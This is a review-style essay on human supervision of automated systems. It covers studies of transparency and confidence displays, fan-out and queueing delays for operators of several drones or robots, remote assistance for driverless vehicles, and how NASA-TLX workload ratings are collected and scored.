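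There is little direct evidence that configural displays save supervisors time. Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which graphics that mapped a system's limits and relationships onto visible features helped operators understand and predict what automation would do. Better understanding could shorten decisions, but it doesn't show that they were faster. To test the claim, an experimenter would have to show the same operators the same values as numbers and as shapes, and compare speed and errors.

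### One score instead of several readings

A summary indicator reduces complicated sensor data to a single score. *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) tested three of these indicators in a mock disaster area. They gave scores from 0 to 1 for signs of human activity, radiation and noise in the robot's laser sensor.

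Ruan and colleagues recruited 16 university staff and students and analysed data from 14. Participants searched for victims with a robot that followed a planned route, and they could switch to driving it themselves. They also had to judge continuously whether pairs of 3D objects were identical or mirror images. Each person completed one five-minute mission with the indicators and one without.

When they had the indicators, participants switched control sooner after the situation changed (p = 0.040). They also reported less workload on the NASA-TLX (p = 0.007) and more trust in their own picture of the situation (p = 0.031). They did not find significantly more victims or do significantly better on the object task.

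The faster switching may not be due to the indicators, because a warning sound played whenever a score rose and could have drawn people's attention on its own. The sound also delayed some participants, who waited for it to finish, which took three seconds, before they switched. Participants had learned in training to take control when the situation changed, so the experiment mostly measured how fast they noticed a change, not how fast they chose between options. Ruan and colleagues call the work exploratory and did not correct for testing 12 measures. None of the three results would pass a strict correction, which requires p to be below about 0.004.

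### Showing an adviser's reasons

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) ran a larger test of transparency with 131 undergraduates (average age 20) in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. In each of 200 missions, students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send to a search area. They had to compare the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot them, and the weights of these factors varied between missions. Rain and other conditions could change a vehicle's values only if they lay on its path.

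An automated adviser recommended one of two vehicles and was right 75% of the time. Students had 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or choose the other vehicle. In half the missions, the display showed only how much weight the adviser gave to each factor. In the other half, the display also showed which vehicle the adviser rated better on each factor, and bar graphs of how the adviser calculated the scores, including the conditions it took into account. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft call these low and high transparency. High transparency covers all three levels of Chen and colleagues' model.

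| Measure | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Mean time for a correct decision (seconds) | 11.67 | 10.68 |
| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.52 | 4.24 |
| Trust rating (1 to 5) | 2.41 | 2.60 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in rejecting wrong advice. High transparency shortened correct decisions by 0.99 seconds, or 8%, even though the students had more information on the screen. The graphs spared them some arithmetic, which probably saved more time than reading the graphs took.

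Across missions with correct and wrong advice, students were right about 82.5% of the time when the adviser's transparency was low and 86.5% when it was high. In 20 earlier practice missions without the adviser, they were right about 83% of the time and took about 14.2 seconds per mission. With the low-transparency adviser, students were therefore faster than in practice but about as accurate, and some of the gain in speed may have come from practice.

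Students accepted about seven of every 25 wrong recommendations at either level of transparency, even though the detailed display often contained a visible clue to the error. If the adviser had overlooked rain on a vehicle's path, for example, the rain symbol was missing from the graph. Students could spot this only by comparing the graph with the map, because the calculation in the graph looked as complete as a correct one.

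High transparency improved students' overall ability to tell right advice from wrong, but also made them more inclined to agree. These effects reinforced each other when the advice was right and roughly cancelled out when it was wrong. The display may have saved time because students checked faster, or because the graphs looked convincing and students checked less. The average times don't distinguish between these explanations. The published mean combines correct acceptances with correct rejections, and it excludes answers given after the 25-second limit because these counted as wrong.

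In other experiments too, giving people more information about the advice did little to help them reject it when it was wrong. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), people accepted 94% of correct recommendations with high transparency and 88% with medium, but rejected wrong ones about equally often at both levels. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (2023), where participants searched for a hostile ship, an explanation raised trust from 5.03 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale, but participants still followed wrong advice 71% of the time, as often as without it.

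One possible cause is that these displays combined an explanation with a recommendation. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* that this combination may encourage automation bias, and that people might do better with the extra information alone. As with other information support, showing only the information could reduce the time saved.

### Showing how confident the machine is

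A display can also help operators decide which advice to check by showing how confident the machine is. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft gave 67 of their 131 students this information with each recommendation. Students learned in training that "highly" confident advice was right 90% of the time and "somewhat" confident advice 60% of the time.

| Measure | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
|---|---|---|
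| Correct advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Mean time for a correct decision (seconds) | 11.99 | 10.28 |
| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.47 | 4.18 |

Students took 1.71 seconds, or 17%, longer to reach a correct decision when the adviser was less confident. They spent the extra time where errors were most common, as calibrated trust would require. They decided faster when the advice was highly confident, but they also missed more of its errors.

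The two kinds of mission were equally frequent, and the gains and losses evened out. Students who saw the confidence labels averaged 11.07 seconds per correct decision, compared with 11.29 for those who did not, and they were no more accurate. A detailed display also did not help students catch more errors when the adviser's confidence was low.

A sharper difference between high and low confidence can be more useful. In a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots used an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Its advice was right 89% of the time when it showed high confidence and 25% when it showed low confidence. Pilots with this information followed wrong advice less often than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability. Many rejected all low-confidence advice. This rule is quick and, at 25% accuracy, usually a good one, but it also rejects the advice that was right.

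Changing how an aid expresses its certainty may not be enough to improve how people use it. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite experiments from 2017 and 2019 in which Bartlett and McCarley expressed an aid's certainty as a rating, as odds or as a percentage, and none of these formats improved how people used the aid. However, alarms with several levels of likelihood have helped people who were doing another task at the same time. These people have less time to verify each alarm, so they may benefit more from a hint about which ones to check.

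Some information can also be given in training, where it adds nothing to read during the decision itself. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes two experiments on avoiding collisions at sea with a decision aid. Showing confidence estimates beside the aid's recommendations did not help. But when the instructions explained which features of the situation the aid used, people followed it more and performed better.

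### Letting operators choose how much they see

If extra detail helps only some decisions, operators could open it when they want it. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments with a version of the vehicle task. In the first, 73 undergraduates each completed 150 missions with an adviser that was right 80% of the time. The display was fixed at low transparency for 50 missions and at high transparency for another 50. In the remaining 50, the students chose the level themselves.

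Across both experiments, participants chose high transparency in 41% of missions, and more often when a mission seemed difficult. Higher stakes made no difference to how often they chose it, even though a wrong choice in a high-risk mission cost them more of their bonus. This suggests that designers should not count on operators to look more closely when a mistake would do more harm, although the risk of losing money may be a weak substitute for real danger.

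Participants did not use the advice more accurately when they could choose the transparency level than when it was fixed at high or low. Fixed high transparency shortened decisions compared with fixed low transparency but did not improve accuracy in this experiment. Participants had six seconds to study the task at the start of each mission, which may have reduced the benefit of the detailed display. When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled the results of their laboratory's experiments with this task, however, they found that high transparency improved accuracy and reduced decision time and workload.

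Requiring people to view all the available information can slow their decisions. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which some participants requested explanations as needed and others had to step through all of them in a fixed order. Those who could choose requested explanations in 68% of trials. They decided faster than the others and were about equally accurate.

### Extra information that encouraged complacency

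*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments in which more detail led to worse results. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while watching camera feeds for threats. When the convoy approached a possible hazard, a program recommended a detour, and participants accepted or rejected it. Its recommendations were correct 66% of the time.

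Participants worked at one of three levels of transparency. The first group saw only the program's recommendation. The second also saw the reason for it, such as dense fog on the main route. The third also saw when the program had received the information, so they could judge how old it was.

In the first experiment, 60 people aged 18 to 32, recruited through a university, had information about their current route but not about the detour. When they saw the reason for a recommendation, they accepted wrong recommendations less often, which was Wright and colleagues' measure of complacency. Adding the time of the report reversed some of this benefit. Wright and colleagues conclude that the time made the situation ambiguous. A participant who learned that a fog report was an hour old still didn't know whether the fog had cleared, and had to consider this while watching for threats.

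In the second experiment, where participants also had information about the detour, seeing the reason had little effect on complacency. When the report's time was added, participants again performed worse, and they also decided faster. Given the worse performance, they probably decided faster because they thought less about their decisions.

These results complicate advice from Chen and colleagues, who recommend making the age of information visible because an old weather report could invalidate a plan. They also describe a study by Rovira and colleagues in which a display used green, yellow and red to show how reliable each source was, taking into account factors such as the age of the information. When task demands were high, performance fell less among people with this display than among people without it. The colours gave people a ready assessment of reliability, which they would have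 had to work out themselves from a time of receipt.

### An Army experiment with pilots

Evidence from trained operators seems to contradict the student experiments. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) studied 24 US Army aviators with an average of 2,590 flight hours and concluded that transparent displays raised workload.

The pilots did four tasks at once on a computer: responding to lights, tuning radios, keeping a moving circle on target with a joystick and managing fuel tanks. A program estimated their workload and could take over tasks when it rose too high, which is called adaptive automation. The transparent display had an extra panel showing the workload estimate and the thresholds for taking over or returning a task. With the opaque display, pilots saw only the switches for the automation.

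Vogl and colleagues also varied the handover. In the voluntary version, a switch changed colour to suggest a handover and the pilot decided whether to make it. In the forced version, the program took or returned the task by itself. Each pilot completed a 10-minute session with all four combinations. The table gives the average results.

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
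|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Workload rating during the tasks (1 to 10) | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Score for responding to lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Understanding the situation (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projecting what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
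| Gaze on the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

The finding on workload is based on a composite of ten measures (p = 0.002), including ratings, heart and eye data, and task performance. The pilots' own ratings did not differ significantly between the displays, either during the tasks or afterwards. Only multitasking efficiency and the score for responding to lights differed significantly.

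The multitasking and monitoring scores both seem to have been better with the transparent display. Vogl and colleagues reversed the sign of the performance scores before analysis so that a higher number would always mean more workload, and the table above restores the original direction. Yet they describe both multitasking and monitoring as worse with the transparent display. Unless their table of averages contains an error, that conclusion is backwards, and the case for higher workload is weak.

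The results for situation awareness are also mixed. Pilots understood the current situation better with the opaque display but, according to the averages, were much better at projecting what would happen next with the transparent one. The report nevertheless describes both as better with the opaque display. Better projection with the transparent display would make sense, because its extra panel included a forecast of workload for the next five seconds.

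A composite of trust measures was higher with voluntary handovers than with forced ones (p = 0.002), but did not differ significantly between the displays (p = 0.098). The difference between handover methods came mainly from where pilots looked. They looked at the automated fuel task about twice as much after forced handovers (26%) as after voluntary ones (13%). The trust questionnaire showed no significant difference.

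Vogl and colleagues take it as a sign of trust when pilots look less at a task they have handed over, but there are other explanations for the difference. After a forced handover, a pilot may look at the task to find out what happened. Pilots who choose the handover can also give away the tasks that worry them least. The pilots understood the situation better with voluntary handovers, which fits the idea that they had to work out what had happened after forced ones.

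### Why the results differ

The number of tasks may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. The students made one decision at a time and could spend all of that time looking at the adviser's graphs, while the pilots had to take time from four other tasks to look at the extra panel. But in a 2023 version of the vehicle task, Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft gave participants other work to do at the same time, and higher transparency still made them more accurate without slowing their decisions or raising their workload.

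The information in the displays seems more important. The students saw the adviser's reasons for the choice in front of them, so they had fewer calculations to do. The pilots saw why the automation might take over a task, which could help them anticipate a handover but didn't help them tune a radio or balance the fuel. The convoy experiments point the same way, since the reason for a detour helped in the first of them and the time of the report did not.

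Expertise is a weaker explanation. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report that transparency has generally improved performance in studies of experts in realistic simulations, including soldiers and people supervising nuclear plants, ships and automated cars. They still urge caution when decisions are urgent, as can happen in ship navigation. Experienced pilots may also be novices with a new display, and Vogl and colleagues' participants had only short practice sessions with theirs.

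*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a 2022 review, cites an earlier review of five experiments in which more transparency did not consistently improve performance.

The Army experiment can't show how transparency affects decision time, because it did not time individual decisions to accept or reject advice. An experimenter could separate the explanations by asking pilots to accept or reject recommendations, showing them either the reasons for each one or the state of the automation, and varying the number of other tasks. Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays for demanding flights, with more detail available on request. The students who could request detail used advice no more accurately than those who couldn't, so this design also needs testing with pilots.

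## How delays build up when one person supervises several machines

While a person supervising several machines deals with one of them, the others may be waiting. A slow decision about one drone can therefore delay help for another drone with a quite different problem.

### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

Neglect time is how long a machine can run without the operator before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to restore that level. According to *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007), this time covers working out the robot's situation, deciding what to tell it and entering the command.

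The basic formula for fan-out uses only these two times:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can fly alone for 90 seconds and then needs the operator for 15. During the 90 seconds, the operator can help 90 / 15 = 6 other drones and return to the first just as it needs help again. The operator can therefore supervise 7 drones.

This works only if the drones need help one after another, like patients with appointments. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time a drone spends waiting for attention:

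fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 15 seconds of waiting, the result drops from 7 drones to 4 (90 / 30 + 1). Cummings and Mitchell treat this as an upper limit, not an exact prediction of how many drones a person can control. Both formulas also assume the machines are alike and work independently.

Crandall and Cummings note that a shorter interaction is not always better, and that neglect time does not fully describe how well a robot performs while it is alone. An operator who gives a robot a hasty command finishes sooner but may have to return to it sooner.

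### Where the waiting comes from

Suppose drone B strays off course while the operator is helping drone A. The operator finishes with A 10 seconds later but does not notice B's problem for another 20. Understanding the problem and sending a new route then takes 15 seconds. By then B has been off course for 45 seconds, although the operator worked on it for only 15.

The drone first waits 10 seconds in the queue, because people can seldom make two complex decisions at once. It then waits 20 seconds because the operator has lost situation awareness, and another 15 during the interaction itself. Cummings and Mitchell count those last 15 seconds as interaction time, so only the other 30 go into the formula as waiting time. If every drone waited this long, fan-out would be 90 / 45 + 1 = 3.

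The operator spends part of the interaction remembering what a drone was doing before they turned away from it. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure this time separately, because mouse clicks showed which drone the operator was working on but not when the operator had understood its situation.

### How much waiting reduces capacity

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits in a simulation with 12 students, reserve officer trainees and active-duty military personnel aged 20 to 42. Nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated drones on real missions. Each supervised four drones attacking air defences in two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and the other with 13.

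Each participant worked with one of four kinds of support, which left only three people in each group. One group had a table of the schedule, another had a graphical timeline, and a third had a timeline that also flagged busy periods and recommended changes. In the fourth group, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the participant vetoed this within 30 seconds.

| Source of the wait | Mean (seconds) | Standard deviation (seconds) |
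|---|---|---|
| During the interaction | 81.5 | 57.6 |
| In the queue | 35.0 | 43.4 |
| Until the operator noticed the need | 263.7 | 239.7 |

The paper does not make clear whether these figures are session totals or averages per event. Failure to notice a problem accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the busier one.

In the busier session, adding the waits to the formula cut predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the kind of support. A cut of 67% would reduce a capacity of nine drones to three. The smallest cut was in the group whose computer fired unless vetoed. These participants had to step in on arming and firing only for exceptions, but they still had to change routes when something unexpected happened, and they did not always notice that a drone needed a new route.

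The group that received recommendations had more trouble. When they had nothing else to do, they kept trying to smooth out the busy periods the computer had predicted, and lost track of the drones. By the revised formula, they could not effectively control even the four drones they had.

The percentages are rough because each group had three people. The wait to notice a problem may also include some decision time. Cummings and Mitchell counted time as this wait when a drone had a problem and the participant was neither dealing with it nor doing another task. A participant who had seen the problem and was studying the map without clicking could look the same in the log as one who had missed it.

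### Why queues grow faster than the work

The revised formula counts a drone's wait in the queue as time used up for the operator, even though the operator spends that time helping another drone. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, is another way to estimate the effect of these waits.

The table below uses a standard model with the same averages, 90 seconds of neglect time and 15 seconds of interaction time. Both times vary randomly, so several drones sometimes need help at the same moment. In the model, the operator notices every problem immediately and helps one drone at a time.

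| Drones | Share of time the operator is busy | Mean wait in the queue (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 2 |
| 4 | 53% | 8 |
| 5 | 64% | 12 |
| 6 | 74% | 17 |
| 7 | 81% | 24 |

With seven drones, the number the basic formula allows, each drone spends longer waiting for the operator's attention than receiving it. This happens even though the operator is idle almost a fifth of the time, because the requests come in clusters. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. By that limit, this operator should supervise no more than five drones.

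If distrust makes each interaction 30% longer, from 15 seconds to 19.5, the mean wait in the queue with five drones rises from 12.3 seconds to 21.0, or by 71%. The time from when a drone needs help until the operator has solved its problem rises from 27.3 seconds to 40.5, or by almost half. The added delay is larger with several drones than with one because each drone in the queue also waits for the extra checks on the drones ahead of it.

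In the model, the drones' needs are unrelated, but in practice one event can make many machines need help at once. Crandall and Cummings included such an event in a test in which people sent robots into a maze to collect objects. The maze "blew up" after eight minutes and destroyed any robot still inside, so several robots could need directions to an exit in the last minute. An average neglect time would not show that peak in demand.

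### Giving four drones more autonomy

More autonomy can lengthen neglect time or shorten interactions. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, in *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022), compared four levels of autonomy in a simulated surveillance task. They analysed data from 41 people with an average age of 24, more than half of whom had never operated a drone.

Participants supervised four drones that flew themselves and photographed soldiers on the ground. In each five-minute mission, participants had to make sure that about 24 targets had the right label (friendly, enemy or neutral) and find an enemy-free route for a convoy. The drones' labels were right about 92% of the time.

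With manual control, participants labelled every target themselves. At the advice level, the drone suggested a label, but participants had to select it from a menu. At the consent level, the drone selected the label and participants confirmed or changed it. At the level called "veto", the drone also confirmed the label, and participants could correct it afterwards. This level had no countdown before the drone acted, unlike the veto rules described earlier.

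| Measure | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| NASA-TLX (0 to 100) | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Participants who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Participants identified significantly more targets at the consent and veto levels than at the other two, with less workload and stress. These measures did not differ significantly between the consent and veto levels. However, participants left more wrong labels uncorrected at the veto level than at any other, because there they could finish a mission without reviewing any labels.

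The difference between advice and consent is surprising, because the drone supplied the same label in both. One likely reason is that confirming a label takes less time than selecting one. If each of 24 targets takes 8 seconds, labelling takes up 64% of a five-minute mission. If a preselected label saves 3 seconds per target, that falls to 40%, leaving more time to look at the other drones' video. But a preselected label may also have encouraged people to agree without looking, and Rebensky and colleagues did not report decision times that could show which happened.

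Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the levels. This result is hard to interpret because Rebensky and colleagues had removed six people whose trust ratings or number of manual photographs were far from the average. They used manual photographs as a sign of distrust, so the analysis left out some of the people who might have reacted most strongly to the drones.

### Commanding groups of robots

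One person can direct many more machines by commanding them in groups. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes a field exercise in November 2021, the last of six in a programme run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). On the main days of data collection, the team had 81 to 93 real drones and ground robots at an Army training site, plus at least 30 simulated ones. A single commander directed them through a virtual reality headset.

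The commander could order the swarm to survey a building without specifying which robots to use. Software then picked suitable robots nearby, which planned their own routes. The commander could also launch dozens of robots at once by starting part of a mission plan that the team had prepared.

When robots work in groups, the fan-out formula counts groups instead of individual robots. If 100 robots are split into four groups of 25, and each group has a neglect time of 90 seconds, an interaction time of 15 seconds and a waiting time of 15 seconds, one person can supervise all 100. This holds only while each group needs no more attention than a single robot. When robots in the exercise blocked one another's paths, they first tried to solve the problem themselves. If they could not, the commander had to move them or give them a new task, so a group of 25 could need many separate interactions.

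Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from body sensors, voice and background noise. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so for the visual part they used an average from a model of a different task. They counted a score of 60 or more out of 100 as overload.

Across 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates reached that level, or 3.1% (the paper gives 3.2%). The share rose to 16% during a 35-minute period when visitors were watching and the commander tried to keep as many robots as possible moving. The commander also reported high stress during this period. The stress probably inflated the estimates because it raises heart rate.

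The longest unbroken overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. It came the following day, when the network kept failing and the team was restarting the system with only 30 simulated robots. Technical faults may therefore burden a commander more than a large swarm that is working properly.

Distrust could also make commanders choose robots individually instead of giving one group command. One commander felt "red lined" when they could not trust the software to choose robots and had to keep writing detailed commands. On one shift, the software assigned real and simulated robots alike, and launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew. The commander therefore had to pick out simulated drones by hand, which takes much longer than a quick check.

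Adams and colleagues answer "Yes" to the question in their title. The exercise supports that answer for an expert with a crew, but provides little evidence about ordinary operators. Only two commanders took part, and both had helped develop the system and used its interface for three to eight hours a week. Other people changed batteries, watched for danger and ran the software that passed on commands. A low rate of overload also does not show how long the robots waited for instructions.

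### When the number of machines changes

Machines can join or leave during a mission, for example when batteries run out. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how such changes affect people who are only watching. They recruited 34 participants online and showed them seven-second clips of coloured drones flying across a map. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

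In the first study, 16 participants watched clips of swarms of 4 to 20 drones. From one clip to the next, the swarm grew by two drones, shrank by two or stayed the same size. For a given number of drones, workload was usually the same or higher after a clip with two more drones, and the same or lower after a clip with two fewer. Accuracy hardly depended on whether the swarm had grown or shrunk.

In the second study, 18 participants supervised 8 to 24 drones, and the number of drones changed by up to 16 at a time. Changes of four affected workload similarly to changes of two, but the pattern disappeared with changes of eight or more. Instead, accuracy fell after large increases and rose after large decreases. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large change startles people into a mental reset.

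That explanation is speculative. The paper reports no significance tests, and participants may have kept each rating close to the one before. Watching for a missing drone is also much simpler than deciding what to do about it. Still, the drop in accuracy after large increases is a reason to hand over machines a few at a time when the mission allows.

### Remote assistants for driverless vehicles

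The largest fleets with remote human help are now on public roads. The robotaxi company Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 vehicles per assistant, but it is not a fan-out in the sense of the formulas, because the assistants do not monitor particular vehicles. They respond to requests for help from vehicles, and the vehicle can reject their advice.

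When vehicles request help, the supervisor spends much less time waiting to notice a problem, which was the longest wait in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation. This depends on the vehicle detecting that it needs help, because it will not send a request if it wrongly classifies a situation as safe.

How busy the assistants are depends on how often vehicles request help and how long each answer takes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven companies questioned refused to disclose how often assistants step in. Waymo reports 70 assistants on duty around the clock and more than 400,000 rides a week, so even if the assistants were always busy, they could spend at most about 106 seconds per ride on average. The true figure is probably much lower.

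The companies have also published little about how fast people answer. Markey's office asked them for the time from a vehicle's request until a human begins to deal with it. The figures in its report are mostly one-way network delays, which are much shorter:

| Company | One-way network delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Waymo | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad |
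| Nuro | 200 |
| Motional | 300 from vehicle to assistant, 80 back |
| Zoox | At worst 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given |

A message can arrive in 0.15 seconds and then wait a minute for a free assistant. No US federal standard limits either delay.

A fast answer can also be wrong. Markey's office cites a US National Transportation Safety Board investigation that found a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after an assistant gave the vehicle incorrect information.

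Companies can make a late answer less dangerous by having the vehicle stop. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, explains in its letter to Markey that if a truck's request goes unanswered, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. The wait then delays the truck rather than causing a crash. On a crowded city street, however, a stopped vehicle can get in the way of others.

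Delays built up in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across the city. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the surge in requests created a backlog, and some of the delayed responses added to the congestion.

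In a hypothetical fleet, 70 assistants who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 140 requests a minute. If 200 requests a minute arrive for 10 minutes, 600 vehicles are still waiting at the end, and the last of them waits more than 4 minutes. A shared pool of assistants copes well when a few vehicles happen to send requests at the same time, but not when one event affects the whole fleet.

According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so assistants might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system treats each vehicle as a separate case, as the fan-out formulas do.

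Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that Waymo had announced software changes to handle power cuts better. In the example, if each answer takes 30 seconds, the company would need 100 assistants to keep up with 200 requests a minute. The 70 assistants could keep up if the software cut requests by 30%, or if each answer took 21 seconds.

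## Measuring workload with NASA-TLX and other methods

The fan-out formulas show how busy a supervisor is, but not how much mental capacity the work takes. To find out, researchers ask operators for ratings, time their responses to a second task, or record signals from the body.

### How operators fill in NASA-TLX

The most widely used questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Hart and Staveland introduced it in 1988 in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, after 16 experiments whose tasks ranged from simple laboratory exercises to simulated flights. They define workload as the burden on the operator of reaching a certain level of performance. This definition is broader than mental capacity, so the questionnaire also covers physical demand and frustration.

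Scoring takes four steps:

1. After the task, the operator marks a point on each of six lines. Each line has 20 equal intervals, which gives ratings from 0 to 100 in steps of 5.
2. The operator then sees the six scales in pairs, 15 in all, and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload.
3. The number of times the operator picks a scale is its weight, from 0 to 5. The weights always add up to 15.
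4. The experimenter multiplies each rating by its weight, adds up the results and divides by 15.

The table shows invented answers from someone who has just supervised four drones.

| Scale | What the operator rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, remembering, searching | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | Pushing, pulling, turning, controlling | 20 | 0 | 0 |
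| Temporal demand | Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Performance | Success in reaching the goals (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | How hard they had to work | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | Insecurity, irritation, stress | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | | 320 | 15 | 990 |

The weighted score is 990 / 15 = 66. The unweighted or "raw" version skips the pairwise comparisons and averages the six ratings, which gives 320 / 6 ≈ 53. The weighted score is 13 points higher because this operator gave the most weight to the scales with the highest ratings.

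The low end of the performance scale means good performance, so that a higher number adds to the workload score on all six scales. NASA warns participants in its instructions that this order "has been confusing for some people". An operator who did very well but mistakenly marks 90 instead of 10 raises their raw score by 80 / 6, or about 13 points. The experimenter can look for such mistakes by comparing the ratings with measured results, but some mismatches occur because operators misjudge how well they did.

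The performance scale can also distort the workload score when people read it correctly. An operator who works much harder to keep up may still perform well, and the good performance rating then lowers the score.

### Whether the weights are worth collecting

Hart and Staveland used weights because people mean different things by workload, some thinking mainly of time pressure and others of effort. But collecting the weights takes time, and researchers often skip them, as *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) points out. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) reviewed 550 studies, 29 of which compared the weighted version with the unweighted, or raw, version. The raw version was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest.

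Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues (2021), in *Weight watchers*, see problems with both the raw and weighted versions. The raw version treats all six scales as equally important. The weighted version uses pairwise comparisons that don't allow ties, so anyone who answers consistently gives the scales weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The least important scale then drops out, and the most important one can't count for more than a third of the score.

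One alternative they suggest is the Swing method, in which the operator gives 100 points to the most important scale and up to 100 to each of the others. If the drone supervisor gave mental demand 100 points and every other scale 10, mental demand would make up 100/150, or 67%, of the score, and the overall score would be 69.

Mansikka and Virtanen (2026), in *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions*, used Swing weights with 20 combat-ready F/A-18 pilots, who flew 716 simulator missions. At least one pilot gave mental demand 49% of the weight, which the standard pairwise comparisons would not have allowed. On average, though, weighting changed the score only a little, from 43.2 to 47.0. The raw, unweighted version is probably good enough for comparing two displays in the same experiment, as long as the experimenter states which version they used.

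### Whether the ratings can be averaged at all

Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023), in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, question whether the ratings' level of measurement supports the arithmetic done on them. If ratings only put experiences in order, then 60 is more than 40 by an unknown amount, and an average of such numbers has no clear meaning.

In a simplified example with only two scales, an operator rates display A at 10 and 90 and display B at 45 and 45, so A has the higher average, at 50 versus 45. Stretching the lower half of the scale so that 45 becomes 55, while 10 and 90 stay the same, preserves the order of the ratings but gives B the higher average, at 55 versus 50. If the ratings contain only an order, neither version of the scale is more correct than the other.

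Some evidence suggests that the intervals between scores are uneven. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2015 finding by Estes that ratings follow an S-shaped curve as workload rises. A score of 80 therefore doesn't mean a third more workload than a score of 60.

Defenders of the questionnaire have two replies. Hart and Staveland concede that people give the same task widely different numbers, but found that people rank tasks quite consistently and that the differences between tasks are also reasonably consistent. *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX*, from 2014, argues that constructs such as workload don't have to correspond to anything real and that their purpose is to predict. On that view, averaging is acceptable if the average predicts something useful, such as errors.

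The predictions can be poor, so the second reply holds only where someone has checked them. In an experiment by Babaei and colleagues, the correlation between raw scores and typing performance was only −0.23. An experimenter can avoid part of the problem by looking at the six ratings separately. If an operator rates display B higher than display A on every scale, B stays higher however the scales are stretched.

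### Ratings from memory

Operators usually fill in NASA-TLX after the task. Suppose workload during a 20-minute mission is 30 for 18 minutes and 95 for the other 2, which averages 36.5. An operator who gives a single rating afterwards could be reporting the average, the peak or something in between, and a designer can't tell which from the rating. The difference matters because a missed deadline is most likely during the 2-minute peak.

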